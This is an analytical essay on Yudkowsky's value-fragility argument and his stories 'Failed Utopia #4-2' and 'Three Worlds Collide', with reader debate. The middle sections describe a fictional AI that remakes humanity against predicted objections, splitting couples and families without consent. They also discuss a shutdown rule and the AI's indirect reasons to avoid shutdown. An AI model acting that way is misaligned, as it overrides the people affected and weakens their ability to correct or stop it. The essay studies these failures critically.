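# Fiction and the fragility of value in "Failed Utopia #4-2" and "Three Worlds Collide"

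## The argument for value fragility in January 2009

Value fragility is the claim that leaving out or changing one part of human values can destroy almost all the worth of a future shaped by the altered values. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence (AI) and rationality, set it out in *Value is Fragile*, an essay of 29 January 2009. Within the same few weeks, he published two pieces of fiction about minds whose values differ from human ones. In the short story *Failed Utopia #4-2*, a powerful AI remakes human life to make people happy, and nearly everyone hates the outcome. In the novella *Three Worlds Collide*, a human starship meets two alien species whose moralities conflict with the crew's and with each other.

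All three appeared on Overcoming Bias, a blog about errors in human reasoning. Its main authors at the time were Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson. In late 2008 the two had argued there about how suddenly advanced AI might arrive and how much power a single system could gain, and their exchange later became a book. Yudkowsky's posts later moved to the website LessWrong, where readers kept commenting on them for years.

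*Value is Fragile* came near the end of Yudkowsky's Fun Theory series, which was about what would make a very good future worth living in. On 18 January he published *In Praise of Boredom*, which contains the fullest version of an argument that *Value is Fragile* only sketches. *Interpersonal Entanglement*, on love and sympathy between minds, followed on 20 January, and the short story *Failed Utopia #4-2* on 21 January. *Value is Fragile* came out on 29 January, and the novella *Three Worlds Collide* appeared in eight daily parts from 30 January to 6 February.

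Yudkowsky's worry was practical. He wanted someone to build Friendly AI, his term for a powerful AI whose goals are good for humanity. He pictured such a system as having a utility function, a rule that scores outcomes, and trying to get the highest score it can. That rule would have to include human values. Complexity of value is the claim that these values have many parts and that no simple rule can stand in for them. One can accept complexity and reject fragility by holding that losing one part among many removes only a small share of the total value. The difference matters most for a near miss, an outcome that follows from goals that are almost right. Complexity makes near misses likely, and if values are also fragile, a near miss can be about as bad as missing altogether.

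### The main claim and the three minds

Yudkowsky opens *Value is Fragile* with the statement that draws on more of his earlier writing than any other: a future will contain "almost nothing of worth" unless the goal system that shapes it has reliably inherited human morals and metamorals in detail. He does not define metamorals, but the word roughly covers the standards by which people criticise and revise their own morals. He says the claim holds "with very high probability". It concerns what steers the future, not who lives in it, so human bodies and customs could disappear without breaking the inheritance.

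He then describes three minds, each missing one thing. The first has almost all of human value but lacks boredom, by which he means the desire not to do the same thing over and over. It replays a single highly optimized experience until the end of time, everywhere its influence can reach.

The second mind knows which feelings humans most enjoy, but not that those feelings are supposed to refer to real events. It feels that it has made an important discovery, found the perfect lover or helped a friend, but it has done none of these things. Yudkowsky likens it to an experience machine, the philosopher Robert Nozick's imaginary device that gives its user any experience on request. He writes that the future would have been good if the mind had pursued both the feelings and the events they are about.

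The third mind has the opposite defect. It values everything humans value except subjective experience, so it makes genuine discoveries that nobody is there to enjoy. Yudkowsky is less confident about this example, saying he does not quite know that such a mind is possible, because consciousness still confuses him.

From these cases he concludes that human value has more than one dimension whose loss alone would make the future worthless. He adds that "Not every single blow will shatter all value", so an example of a harmless loss does not refute him. One commenter on the essay suggested such a loss, the human taste for salt and sugar, which the commenter considered an accident of history that could go without much regret. Another thought "fragile" was the wrong word, and compared value to a tower that stands on four large beams rather than 25 small ones.

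That comparison is a good one, and it suggests why the three minds are such effective examples. Boredom, reference to real events and consciousness are conditions on how much other goods, such as music and friendship, count. Music that nobody hears, or a friendship with nobody at the other end, loses most of its worth even if everything else is in place. Removing one of these conditions therefore harms every good at once, as a product falls to zero when any one of its factors does. Removing music is more like removing one term from a sum, and would leave the future poorer but probably not empty.

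Yudkowsky gives no separate argument that the replayed experience or the imaginary lover is worthless. He relies on readers to see them that way, and some don't. A later commenter on LessWrong rejected the verdict on the first mind. Another, commenting on *In Praise of Boredom*, saw no reason not to collapse into "orgasmium", matter that does nothing but feel pleasure, once there was no more suffering elsewhere to prevent. Someone who holds that only pleasant experience matters would consider the first two futures excellent and only the third empty. The examples show that value is fragile for people who already care about variety and truth as well as pleasure. Most people do, but the examples will not persuade those who don't.

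### The reply to readers who would welcome any alien future

Much of *Value is Fragile* addresses an imagined critic who finds this argument provincial. The critic says that a galactic civilization might be nothing like humanity and still find great value in its own goals, so the future shouldn't be bound to the prejudices of one species. Yudkowsky has some sympathy for this view because he grew up on the same science fiction, in which the villains enslave aliens for looking different and the heroes embrace them. He has no objection to strange beings who trade unimaginable goods and pursue pleasures he could never share. He writes that such a future is what we get "if things go right".

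He disagrees about where such a future would come from. Valuable things appear because some agent values them and acts to bring them about. A paperclip maximizer, his stock example of an AI whose utility function counts only paperclips, does not value a variety of minds and will not create it. Some humans want variety and want the future to be greater than the past, and those wishes are physically based in human brains. Once those values stop influencing events, nothing will work to restore them. The critic cannot appeal to improvement either, because improvement requires a standard, and that standard is in the same brains.

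He also argues that the critic goes wrong because people who try to think as citizens of the cosmos discard the values that look obviously human and keep the others without noticing. They imagine strange alien worlds they could appreciate, rather than a machine without feelings turning all reachable matter into paperclips, so they never consider an outcome bad enough to protest. Anyone who would protest, and who would prefer sentient beings with varied and enjoyable lives who learn and choose freely, is already relying on a long list of human values.

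This is a strong answer to someone who claims to welcome anything at all. Hanson's doubt was harder to address. He wrote in the comments that he had read all of Yudkowsky's posts and still disagreed with this "grand conclusion". He asked whether the universe was terribly lucky to have produced human-like values, or whether good values become rare only at the stage after ours. Yudkowsky replied that evolution's winding path looks fortunate because humans judge it by the values it produced. That explains away the apparent luck, since any creature with values would think well of its own origins, but it does not settle how far a successor's values could drift before a human should judge its civilization worthless.

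Yudkowsky's own estimates in that thread suggest that evolved aliens could well share some human values. He rated the probability that an evolved alien species has something like pleasure and pain as "high", a human sort of boredom as "medium", and a sense of humour as "low". For a paperclip maximizer that began as self-improving code, or that careless programmers had set going, he lowered pleasure and pain to medium and boredom to low. In *In Praise of Boredom*, he had named sympathy, boredom and consciousness as qualities whose individual loss would remove most of the future's expected value, and added that humans might want to be friends with an alien species that had evolved just these three. He called drawing up such a list a fool's errand, but the list is still in some tension with his demand, eleven days later, for *detailed* inheritance from human morals.

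Another commenter objected from the opposite side that humans have different values, so a future that faithfully followed some weighted sum of them might horrify any particular person, even if it were still better than a galaxy of paperclips. Yudkowsky's main claim is that inheritance from human values is necessary for a good future, which leaves open whether it is sufficient and whose values should shape that future.

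### The arguments the essay does not restate

*Value is Fragile* does not claim to prove its conclusion. Yudkowsky writes that a proper defence would take readers back through about 75% of his posts on Overcoming Bias, and that summarising it would take more than a day. He may write it up some other week, but for now he will "just deliver the conclusion" and assume that his readers know the arguments. Newcomers get the claim, the three minds, the reply to the critic and a list of things they would need to understand first.

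Yudkowsky denied in the comments that the argument's many parts make it weaker. He compared the task to explaining why a randomly chosen lottery ticket won't win to someone who keeps inventing new reasons to expect riches. The core argument is that the space of possible goals is large, the target is small and the aim is poor. If the information that picks out the target is lost, so is the good outcome. The argument is long only because it answers one hopeful suggestion after another about how that information might come back.

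The lottery comparison works only if the target is small relative to the ways an AI might come to have its goals. A lottery has known odds, but one commenter complained that the claim about AI goals has no definite meaning until someone says how to sample from the space of possible utility functions and what "dull" means. Engineers also do not choose goals at random, even when they aim poorly. Yudkowsky's "very high probability" is an informal judgement about how designers are likely to fail, and a reader who has not followed the earlier posts has little to check it against.

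### Would any intelligent mind get bored?

Yudkowsky discusses in some detail the hopeful suggestion that every capable mind will come to dislike repetition, so nobody needs to write boredom into an AI's goals. The reasoning is that humans evolved boredom because it was useful, since a creature that never tires of its routine will miss better ways of doing things and lose out to rivals. If this is right, the first of the three minds could not last, and the case for fragility loses its most vivid example.

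The answer depends on the distinction between instrumental values, which are things an agent wants because they help it get something else, and terminal values, which it wants for their own sake. Natural selection favoured ancestors who explored, because explorers left more descendants. Those ancestors evolved a feeling that drove them to explore, rather than the goal of leaving descendants and a method for calculating when exploration would serve it. The feeling persists even where it serves no reproductive purpose, just as sex remains fun with birth control. Novelty therefore became a terminal value in humans, but another kind of mind could value it only instrumentally.

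How such a mind would behave follows from what computer scientists call the exploration–exploitation tradeoff, the problem of dividing time between trying new options and using the best one found so far. A simplified case shows the logic. Suppose an agent's best known option pays *m* per turn, and *n* turns will remain after this one. An untried option pays an unknown amount *X*, with an average of *μ*, which is less than *m*. Trying it costs *m* − *μ* on average this turn. If *X* turns out to beat *m*, the agent collects the difference on each of the *n* turns that follow. With E standing for the expected value, the trial is worth making when

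*n* × E[max(*X* − *m*, 0)] > *m* − *μ*.

As the agent finds better options, *m* rises and the expected gain on the left shrinks. Time also runs down, so *n* falls. If the untried options are all much alike, the inequality eventually fails and the agent stops exploring for good. A terminal preference for novelty would add an extra amount *b* to the left-hand side whenever the agent does something new. If *b* is large enough, the agent keeps trying new things even when it is certain that none of them will be an improvement. Human boredom works like *b*, a term that efficient exploration doesn't need.

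Yudkowsky describes the same pattern without symbols in *In Praise of Boredom*. A paperclip maximizer would at first invest heavily in research on harvesting stars and making paperclips. As the research yielded less, the maximizer would do less of it and make more paperclips, repeating the most efficient method it knew. A newer version appears in *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). There a superintelligence wants tasty cheesecake and can judge a recipe only by trying it. Given a billion galaxies, it might spend its first million years and one entire galaxy sampling every plausible cheesecake, never the same one twice, while also investigating every technology that could help. It would then turn all the remaining galaxies into the winning recipe and eat that until the end of time, knowing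 but not caring that a human would find this tedious.

Human boredom is also selective in a peculiar way, which makes another mind less likely to develop it by accident. *In Praise of Boredom* observes that people want novelty in a middle range between breathing at one extreme and thinking at the other, neither of which they want to tire of. To a human, a video game level with its pixels in a slightly different shade is still the same level. Aliens who counted the new shade as a new experience would never feel bored, but humans would see them as repeating themselves forever. Aliens with stricter standards for novelty than ours might look at one day in one human life and see no reason to look at the rest.

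Hanson wondered in the replies whether this was the human concept of boredom or only Yudkowsky's. He pointed out that many people are happy to keep winning in the same way year after year, and that they want any new car for status rather than for what they might learn from it. Another reader contrasted people who can enjoy Mario Kart thousands of times with people who must have the new Final Fantasy. This variation supports the claim that value is complex, since it gives a designer even more to get right. It also makes it harder to say that a future with less novelty would be worthless to everyone.

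Commenters on *Value is Fragile* used chess to argue about whether human values are terminal. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, judged positions with a function of 8,000 parts. One commenter argued that engineers could throw away all 8,000 and recover what mattered from the knowledge that the machine's purpose was to win, and that human values are implementation details of the same sort. Another replied that if Deep Blue had drawn joy and meaning from those parts whether or not it won, they would be its real target, and losing them would be a disaster. The reply seems right. Natural selection favored reproduction, but few people would give up love and curiosity for a more efficient way of having descendants.

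Yudkowsky's answer therefore succeeds against the objection as stated. The usefulness of exploring does not imply that a capable mind will want novelty for its own sake. *A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity*, a later LessWrong post, makes a parallel point by separating the behaviours that help an agent learn, the drive that produces those behaviours in humans, and the human habit of valuing curiosity as an end in itself. A capable AI needs the behaviours but could have them without the other two.

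The case is weaker for the further claim that AIs probably will lack a terminal taste for novelty. Natural selection turned a means into an end in humans, and training might do the same in a machine. *Curiosity Isn't Convergent* allows that large language models may get some instrumental strategies mixed into their terminal values. The supplement treats pure calculation as the most likely outcome for a superintelligence, but not a guaranteed one, and is more confident that AIs will not care about the specifically human version of novelty. Under the LessWrong post, one commenter thought that powerful minds would have curiosity drives by default, because such drives are very effective at helping a learner improve. Another listed ways machines could manage without them: copying skills directly from one to another, pooling the experience of a whole fleet, and learning from records of human mistakes.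 The disagreement is about how particular training methods work, so reflecting on the space of possible minds will not resolve it.

A commenter on *Value is Fragile* argued that the reply fully applies only to a "hard takeoff", in which one AI rapidly gains so much power that it has no rivals. An agent with rivals faces new threats and new options, and may never reach the point at which exploring is no longer worthwhile. Yudkowsky and Hanson had debated a closely related question in 2008, and someone who sided with Hanson in that debate had reason to doubt the picture of endless repetition.

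A third complaint was that a machine able to master fusion, nanotechnology and the dismantling of planets could hardly be dull. The cheesecake example contains a fair response, since its interesting period uses up one galaxy in a billion. If the objection about boredom succeeded, the fragility claim would depend on the other two minds, and Yudkowsky was not sure that the third was possible.

### The declared purposes of the two stories

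*Failed Utopia #4-2* illustrates ideas from *Interpersonal Entanglement*, an essay published the day before, in which Yudkowsky argues that removing the intricacy of love between sentient partners would lower the peak complexity of the human species. He introduced *Three Worlds Collide* as a story written to illustrate "some points on naturalistic metaethics" and other issues of rational conduct. Metaethics is the study of what moral claims are about and what could make them true. A naturalistic account relies only on facts about the natural world, such as how a species' brains evolved. The story grew into a novella as he wrote it and was, in his words, "widely popular and widely criticized".

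"Failed Utopia #4-2" is about a single human good that a well-meaning AI might simplify away. "Three Worlds Collide" is about what humans can mean when they call an alien morality wrong, a question that arises even when the aliens' civilization is far from dull. Neither story's purpose is explicitly value fragility.

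## An AI's near-miss paradise in "Failed Utopia #4-2"

"Failed Utopia #4-2" puts one unwilling man into a future much like the one Yudkowsky had criticised in *Interpersonal Entanglement*. That essay starts from a joke someone made in an online chat, that living in a volcano lair with catgirls would be a vast improvement for most of humanity. Yudkowsky adopted this as a minimum standard for utopias. If a grand vision of the future is less fun than the volcano lair, people should choose the lair. He objected to the catgirls, though not to the lair, and used the word to mean made-to-order romantic or sexual partners without conscious minds.

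### The case against partners made to order

Yudkowsky thought romance might be the most complicated thing that people enjoy. Lovers have to understand another human brain, and they draw on the abilities that people use to be kind to friends, negotiate with allies and outsmart enemies. They also sympathize with each other, so one winces when the other does. If someone gets the same pleasure from a mindless partner, only one mind takes part in the romance.

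One commenter replied that an artificial partner could still be challenging. A chess computer has no mind either, but the world's best player might find it a more interesting opponent than any person. Yudkowsky answered that people who love such a partner must either deceive themselves about whether it has a mind or stop caring. Other commenters saw no problem because they thought most people would prefer partners with minds and would make those instead.

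Yudkowsky had more sympathy for the wish behind the fantasy. Natural selection gave men and women conflicting interests. A woman must invest nine months in a child and a man perhaps a few minutes, and only the woman can be certain that the child is hers. The sexes need each other, but selection did not shape either to make the other happy. Some couples are lucky, but the distribution of how often men want sex does not match the distribution for women, and Yudkowsky expected similar mismatches on many other traits. He called this "a statistical sex problem". He also guessed that gay and lesbian couples are happier on average than heterosexual ones, and a quick web search seemed to support this. A commenter offered another explanation, that where society discourages same-sex couples, only people who especially want to be together will form one.

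Yudkowsky could easily imagine men retreating to one side of the galaxy and women to the other, each with their ideal artificial partners, and he found the prospect "kind of sad". He preferred to give both sexes a few psychological nudges, which he bet could remove 90% of the needless frustration for large parts of the population. People would still love someone who was not tailored to them. One reader complained that a nudge is just brain modification for purposes Yudkowsky approves of. Yudkowsky admitted that he couldn't argue that his wish for humanity to stay together should bind anyone who doesn't share it.

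### Stephen Grass wakes up

The story begins in a windowless stone cell where everything falls too slowly. Stephen Grass finds his body younger and leaner, and a fingertip he lost years ago in a knife accident has grown back. An extraordinarily beautiful woman is weeping in one corner and insisting she had nothing to do with it. Stephen assumes someone has kidnapped them both. When he tells her, half joking, not to think of herself as his love interest because he is happily married, she replies, "Not anymore."

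A withered figure appears and tells him that his wife Helen and his daughter Lisa are healthy and will have long, happy lives, but that he will not see them for a long time. The figure explains itself with a fable about a fool, almost wise, who found a lamp containing an infant genie and decided to raise it. The fool's one wish was for people to be happy, because he thought this contained all other wishes. He taught the genie that hard work does people more good than unearned wealth, and that love outlasts possessions. When it asked about drugs, pleasant lies and lives arranged from outside, he made it not want to use them. Above all, he made it never want to tamper with human minds. He gave it 107 precautions in all. The genie then grew up one day, over about three hours.

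The woman explains that somebody programmed a self-improving AI wrongly and that it has become extremely powerful. The figure then lists what it has done for Stephen. He will not age, his body will repair any injury, he can live on cake, and guards in the air will prevent killing. The climate is mild and food is easy to gather, but there is no industry or fast travel, so he and his neighbours will have to rebuild science and technology for themselves.

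The AI's last and worst news is that it has sent all the men to one habitat and all the women to another. It explains that men and women can make each other only somewhat happy, because what each sex wants is too far from what the other is. Closing the gap would mean altering their minds, which the AI does not want to do, so it has created a new kind of person to complement each sex. The weeping woman is one of the verthandi, the men's complements, whose name comes from Norse mythology. She is conscious and about five minutes old. The AI expects both men and women to be considerably happier in about a week.

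Stephen protests, and the AI tells him that it can predict every argument he will make. It also knows how people would have wanted it to work if they had foreseen the results, but it was "not programmed to care". It says Helen will not stay faithful for the decades he would need to reach her. Stephen asks it to die. It replies that about 89.8% of the human species has made the same request, and that one of its precautions sets a threshold of 90%. Moments later it vanishes. Stephen walks out under two small moons, sees Earth as a blue spark, and vomits on the new grass of Mars. The story doesn't name the women's planet, but Yudkowsky's comments make clear that it is Venus. He also suggested in the comments that the AI had moved some of Venus's mass to Mars to give the men a fair share of land.

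Because the verthandi are conscious, the main objection in *Interpersonal Entanglement* does not apply to them. In the comments, Yudkowsky insisted that a verthandi is not a catgirl and asked readers to have some sympathy for a woman who had come into existence five minutes earlier, without a name. He also imagined the verthandi as individuals with different personalities, who move on if a man rejects them. Stephen could therefore have a real relationship with one, including sympathy. But he has lost his wife, his daughter and any say in the matter, and the essay hardly discusses such losses.

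### One goal and 107 precautions

The AI carries out whichever plan would produce the most human happiness without using a method forbidden by its 107 precautions. However well the AI understands a human value, that value can affect its choice only by adding to happiness or by being included in the precautions.

| Human value | Place in the AI's goals | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|
| Health and long life | Adds to happiness | Stops ageing, heals injuries and prevents killing |
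| Compatible love | Adds to happiness | Creates new partners to suit each sex |
| Honesty | On the list | Tells Stephen the truth, though he hates it for doing so |
| An unaltered mind | On the list | Changes bodies, partners and planets instead |
| Existing attachments | Absent | Separates couples, families and friends |
| Consent | Absent | Goes ahead over objections that it predicted |

The precaution about minds leads the AI to separate the sexes. Yudkowsky's own remedy, a few psychological nudges, would tamper with minds, so the programmer's rule forbids it. The AI still wants to fix the mismatch between men and women, and the best plan left is the one Yudkowsky had called sad. The rule does not fully protect people's minds, however. One commenter argued that the AI was still modifying human desires wholesale, only by proxy. Another thought a made-to-order man might well make her happy,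 but she saw no important difference between that and adjusting her mind directly.

The AI's foresight does not help Stephen, because it uses its predictions only to estimate happiness. It knows that he will refuse, grieve and recover. His grief lowers the estimate slightly for about a week, but his refusal has no effect on it. A more intelligent version would predict his refusal more precisely and give it no more weight. The AI tells him that it does not struggle against its programming, and that he may call it evil if that makes him feel better.

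The programmer left out consent because he understood that people can be wrong about what will make them happy. They often are, and an AI that gave way to every objection could do little for anyone. But Stephen's objection does not depend on how happy he will be. He made promises to Helen and wants to keep them. His objection stands even if he will be happier without her, and the AI concedes that he is not really mistaken.

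Some readers responded to the story by proposing additions to the list of 107 precautions. One commenter found it unrealistic that the list didn't cover breaking up marriages. Another was amused to see proposals for numbers 108, 109 and 110, and recalled a cartoon in which an iceberg pierces all 7,000 hulls of a ship and a character asks when humanity will learn to build one with 7,001. The joke is fair, because each new precaution only addresses a danger somebody has thought of, and the AI would still search through all the other possible plans.

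A commenter called Will Pearson tried a different sort of wish, for a future in which he would not regret having made it. Others immediately pointed out that a genie could grant this by removing his capacity for regret, or by killing him. Pearson explained that he meant regret by his present self. The AI would show each possible future to a copy of him as he is now and reject any that the copy regretted, so it would gain nothing by changing the real Pearson later. This is better than a longer list, because it appeals to a person's judgement about whole outcomes. But someone replied years later that no human mind could take in everything that matters about a future, and a copy with a large enough mind might no longer judge as Pearson would. Somebody would have to decide which improvements leave his values intact, which is hard without already knowing what those values are. His approval would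 also not show that the future was good for anyone else.

### The shutdown rule and the figure of 89.8%

The 90% rule shuts down the AI but leaves everything it did in place. Readers found this a poor safeguard. One asked why the programmer had not chosen 70% or 50%, and another thought he should at least have made the AI undo its changes before shutting down. At 89.8%, the AI was about 14 million requests short of the limit, based on the world's population in 2009. The AI's wording suggests that it counts everyone who has ever asked, so the total would not fall if some of them later became content.

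In a 2013 LessWrong discussion, a commenter argued that the ending contradicts the rest of the story, because an AI that can predict every argument must have foreseen that 90% of humanity would want it dead and could have avoided this by doing nothing. The commenter had assumed that triggering a precaution lowers the AI's score. Someone replied that the rule is a fixed constraint under which the AI shuts down if 90% of people ask. Shutting down is neither a goal nor a penalty, so the rule gives the AI no reason to keep the number of requests low.

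That resolves the contradiction but doesn't fully explain why the AI would trigger its own shutdown. An AI that wants people to be happy can do more for them if it continues to exist, so it has an indirect reason to avoid shutdown even when the rule carries no penalty. It would go ahead only if remaking the world at once produced more happiness than any slower plan that kept opposition below 90%. This is plausible in the story, because the changes last after the AI has gone and every day of delay would mean more deaths from old age and more unhappy couples. The AI evidently had further plans, since it tells Stephen to be glad that it did not last longer.

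Another commenter suggested that the programmer had given the AI a huge reward for dying on request. The AI would then look for changes that made people furious at first and happy later, as it did in the story. Someone objected that any sane programmer would also add a larger penalty for having so many people want the AI dead. The 2013 reply had also mentioned the reward idea, but dismissed it as too stupid even for this programmer.

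A different complaint was that 89.8% is far too high. Children under five made up about 9% of the world's population in 2009, so nearly everyone old enough to wish the AI dead must have done so. The commenter loved his wife, but he did not think most people in Stephen's position would wish death on the only being that could reverse what had happened, because they would be in shock. He suspected that the AI had done something much worse that the story leaves out, such as abandoning the world's children on Earth or killing them. Another reader suggested that the AI had taken children from their parents and placed them where they would be better off in the long run, which would make the children angry as well.

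The AI does not want to lie, and it tells Stephen that Lisa is healthy and has a long life ahead of her, which is evidence against mass killing. Opposition would also extend well beyond the happily married to people who had lost a parent, a child or a close friend of the other sex, and to anyone who felt for them. Even so, near-unanimity within minutes or hours is hard to believe. Yudkowsky needed a figure just below 90% for his ending, so it is not evidence of how real people would react.

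### The people the story leaves out

The sharpest criticism in the 2013 discussion concerned sex and gender. One reader thought the story assumed that there are exactly two genders, that everyone is heterosexual, and that people have no use for the other sex except romance. The reader wrote that even a five-year-old would ask about friends who are girls. But the AI never addresses the question, and Stephen never mentions a female colleague or a woman he plays board games with.

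Defenders answered that this world is meant to be wrong. The AI does not speak for Yudkowsky, and its neglect of friendship is one of the ways a nearly right goal goes wrong. The plot also covers perhaps ten minutes in the life of a man in shock, and a longer list of missing people would have weakened the scene.

This is a good defence of what the AI does, but a weaker one of how Yudkowsky tells the story. Stephen has a daughter on the other planet, a loss that has nothing to do with romance, but only the AI mentions her. Stephen asks about Helen, and his last word is Helen's name. The defence also doesn't cover the AI's diagnosis, because Yudkowsky makes the same one in his own voice in *Interpersonal Entanglement*, where he describes the sexes as badly matched and the trouble between them as a problem for the whole species. He and the AI disagree mainly about the remedy.

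Other readers doubted that diagnosis. One argued that autistic and non-autistic people get along well when they try, although their minds differ far more than men's and women's do. Another asked whether people who differ from typical humans as much as men differ from women would get their own planets. Somebody worked out that if the AI separates everyone who might be attracted to each other, each gay man would need a separate planet. The story gives no hint of what happened to gay people, and one commenter guessed that they might be on a moon. An AI that matched people as individuals would have had little reason to sort them by sex. The division probably owes more to the popular saying that men are from Mars and women are from Venus.

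### Readers who liked this world

Many commenters thought the failed utopia sounded fine. One called it an epic improvement on the present and on almost every utopia they had read about. Another pointed out that men and women could meet again in a few decades, which is not long for people who do not age. The story's reputation has stayed mixed. *my favorite depiction of utopia*, a much later post about imagined futures, includes it in a list of "utopian (or utopia-adjacent) worlds".

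Yudkowsky had expected some disagreement but was still a little shocked. He wondered how bad he would have to make a utopia before people stopped defending it. He suspected contrarianism, and asked whether the same readers would have attacked this world if he had titled the story "Successful Utopia #4-2". He also wondered whether a companion story about Helen and her made-to-order man would have led as many women to call her world perfectly fine.

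Commenters gave him simpler explanations. The AI had ended ageing and violence, and this audience cared about both more than most people do. Single readers had no marriage to lose. Others said his earlier posts had convinced them that a powerful AI would most likely kill everyone, so a world of healthy and happy people looked like a narrow escape. One proposed the word "mehtopia" for a future much better than the present but much worse than it could have been.

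Yudkowsky liked the word, and he conceded that he would probably press a button that swapped the present world for this one, because people were dying every day and the new world would leave more time to build a better AI. He added that he did not mean the scenario to be likely, since most programmers this careless would kill everyone. Much of the quarrel was therefore about the word "failed". Admirers compared Mars with Earth in 2009, whereas Yudkowsky compared it with the best future an AI that powerful could have made. Someone can prefer Mars to the present and still agree with him that a great deal has gone wrong. He plainly did not consider this future worthless, as he does the futures left by the minds in *Value is Fragile*.

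The world even meets most of Yudkowsky's own standards. Five days after the story, he published *31 Laws of Fun*, a summary of Fun Theory for authors and futurists. He advises them to change people's bodies and surroundings before their minds, to leave people difficult work they can do themselves, and to keep godlike beings from overshadowing them. The AI does all of this, and avoids overshadowing people by vanishing. But it breaks the law against offering people artificially perfect partners, and it treats humans as material for a more powerful being to arrange.

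The first of the laws creates a difficulty for the story. Under that law, writers should picture a typical day for someone who has been adapting to utopia for a while, because the moment of hearing good news is misleading. Yudkowsky shows only the moment of hearing bad news. A commenter noticed that the same effect must work in reverse, so a world that seems horrifying on the first morning might look quite different to someone who has lived there for years. Stephen's vomiting strongly suggests that the change is cruel to him, but it is weak evidence about his life afterward.

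Some readers who accepted the AI's forecast still disagreed about that later life. One said that two weeks on, Stephen and everyone else would be deliriously happy. Another compared the future Stephen to a wirehead, a person who gets constant pleasure from direct stimulation of the brain. Someone replied that this was bad not for the wirehead "but for the mind who died to create him." Z. M. Davis was horrified because the separated couples would stop wanting to reunite, and donated twenty dollars to the Singularity Institute, the organisation where Yudkowsky worked. Four years later, Davis replied to that comment and retracted much of it. Davis wrote that the new world was not better for everybody, but that the winners gained so much that they could in principle have compensated the losers. Davis now attributed the earlier horror largely to politics.

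A reader called Jiro changed the scenario to try to find out which feature of the world people were reacting to. In one version, the AI creates nobody but works out which existing humans would be happiest together, breaks up every current couple, and places the old partners too far apart to meet. In the other, it breaks up all relationships and gives everyone constant pleasure by wireheading. Both versions keep the coercion and remove the verthandi, so an objection to the first can't be only about artificial partners. Anyone who accepts the first version but not the second has accepted the coercion, but must still want more from a good life than happiness.

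## The Babyeaters, a moral species that eats its children

The AI in "Failed Utopia #4-2" makes people miserable because its programmer left things out of its goals. The first aliens in *Three Worlds Collide* got their moral code from evolution instead. It requires them to eat nearly all of their children, and they follow it more faithfully than most humans follow theirs.

Yudkowsky set the novella in a future he called impossible. AI and molecular nanotechnology never worked and biotechnology only "sort-of" did, yet humanity survived and learned to travel faster than light. One commenter accepted these premises because they let the story have human characters. With no superintelligence to consult, a few people around a conference table must decide how to treat a species whose values horrify them.

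Their ship, the *Impossible Possible World*, has come to investigate a nova and finds an alien ship already there. The aliens immediately transmit petabytes of text and images. An old program translates the alien archive by matching its patterns with those in the human one, and assigns the translation 70% confidence. Part of the aliens' greeting comes out as "You have not kicked us, therefore you eat babies", and the crew laugh.

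A day later the crew has watched the recordings. Tall crystalline creatures bounce over sharp rocks after small fleeing figures that look like round snowflakes, catch them and put them in their mouths. "Babies" is a mistranslation, because the victims are closer to preteens, with tiny bodies but full-sized brains. They protest and scream as the adults eat them. Perhaps one in a hundred survives. The ship's engineer later discovers that the brain is hard crystal and takes about a month to digest, and that the victim is probably in great pain for much of that time.

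### How eating children came to mean good

The ship's psychologist works out a history for the aliens in the first chapter, *The Baby-Eating Aliens (1/8)*. Their ancestors spawned hundreds of young in a season, as many fish do. When they were about as clever as chimpanzees, they began farming crystals for food and formed tribes to guard their land. Each tribe fed its young together in a pen but could not grow enough crystal for them all.

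Every parent had a reason to put as many children as possible into the pen, because more children meant a better chance that one would survive. But the tribe was better off with fewer. If a thousand children equally shared food that could raise only ten to adulthood, they would all starve, but a tribe that killed 990 of them early could raise the other ten. Tribes that killed their excess children therefore raised more adults.

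A parent who secretly spared a child would gain at everyone else's expense, so the system needed enforcement. The Babyeaters treated merciful parents as human tribes treat traitors, and they punished anyone who failed to punish them. They evolved emotions that made them want to enforce the rule. As their societies grew more complex, evolution reused those emotions for honour, friendship and the good of the tribe. Their word for good literally means eating children, and the symbol for wrong is also the symbol for mercy.

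This explains the strange greeting. The humans had held their fire, and the Babyeaters described this good behaviour with the only word they had for it. The psychologist thinks they may have believed that humans literally ate children, since the aliens in nearly all Babyeater science fiction do.

The practice is no longer useful. Once they had the technology, the Babyeaters could have altered themselves to have only one child at a time, but they chose not to. A commenter on the chapter pointed out that eating babies is a terminal value for them. Its benefit to ancient tribes explains how they came to value it, but plays no part in their moral reasoning. In Yudkowsky's account, human boredom arose in a similar way, but the Babyeaters' value is monstrous.

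### How the Babyeaters became peaceful

The Babyeaters once fought only wars of extermination, because they had no notion of forgiveness. They considered anyone who broke a norm wicked, along with anyone who let the offender live. The scientific method gave them the idea of a reasonable mistake. Someone who held a false hypothesis might have reasoned properly from too little evidence, and did not have to die for it. If a large group did something wrong, that was probably a reasonable mistake too.

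Some Babyeaters did not accept that science was moral, and in the last war those who used it killed all the others. The Babyeaters have lived in peace ever since, with a strong taboo against wars between tribes. They still execute individuals who deviate from the norm because of an inherent flaw. The taboo does not clearly protect humans, because a few Babyeater stories feature monsters who spare their children, hate all beauty and must be wiped out.

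Yudkowsky gave the Babyeaters a better record than humanity's in some respects. They have had fewer wars, and they would kill and eat any bad politician. They also leave their ship's shields down and do not attack the humans, even after learning enough to guess how humans see them. The story gives little support for explaining their morality as stupidity or general viciousness.

### Why neither side can convert the other

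One of the officers asks whether the crew could convince the Babyeaters that they are wrong. The Ship's Confessor, whose job is to guard the crew's sanity, gently expresses doubt. In the second chapter, the Babyeaters try to convert the humans instead. They send a long, carefully composed argument for eating children, based on what they consider universal principles so that it will not depend on the instincts of one species.

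One of the Babyeaters' arguments is that a species evolves faster and will survive longer if it produces many young and kills most of them, because this puts its children under stronger selection. They add that every species has a stake in survival. The crew quickly object that the Babyeaters could easily have thousands of young instead of hundreds, which by this reasoning would be better still, but have never done so. One officer suggests offering them a substitute, such as selection among eggs and sperm. The psychologist replies that they were eating babies millions of years before they had heard of evolution, so a better way to evolve would not interest them.

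The ship's commander, Akon, admits that he had thought of writing a similar message to the Babyeaters. It would presumably have failed for the same reason. The psychologist doubts that anyone could persuade them that eating babies was "not a babyeating thing". The joke illustrates the novella's main point about metaethics, which is that a human who calls the practice wrong and a Babyeater who calls it good may not be disagreeing about any fact. The human means that it violates standards concerned with suffering, fairness and so on, while the Babyeater means that it is an instance of eating children. Both claims are true. More intelligence would help each of them apply their own standard, but it would give neither a reason to adopt the other's.

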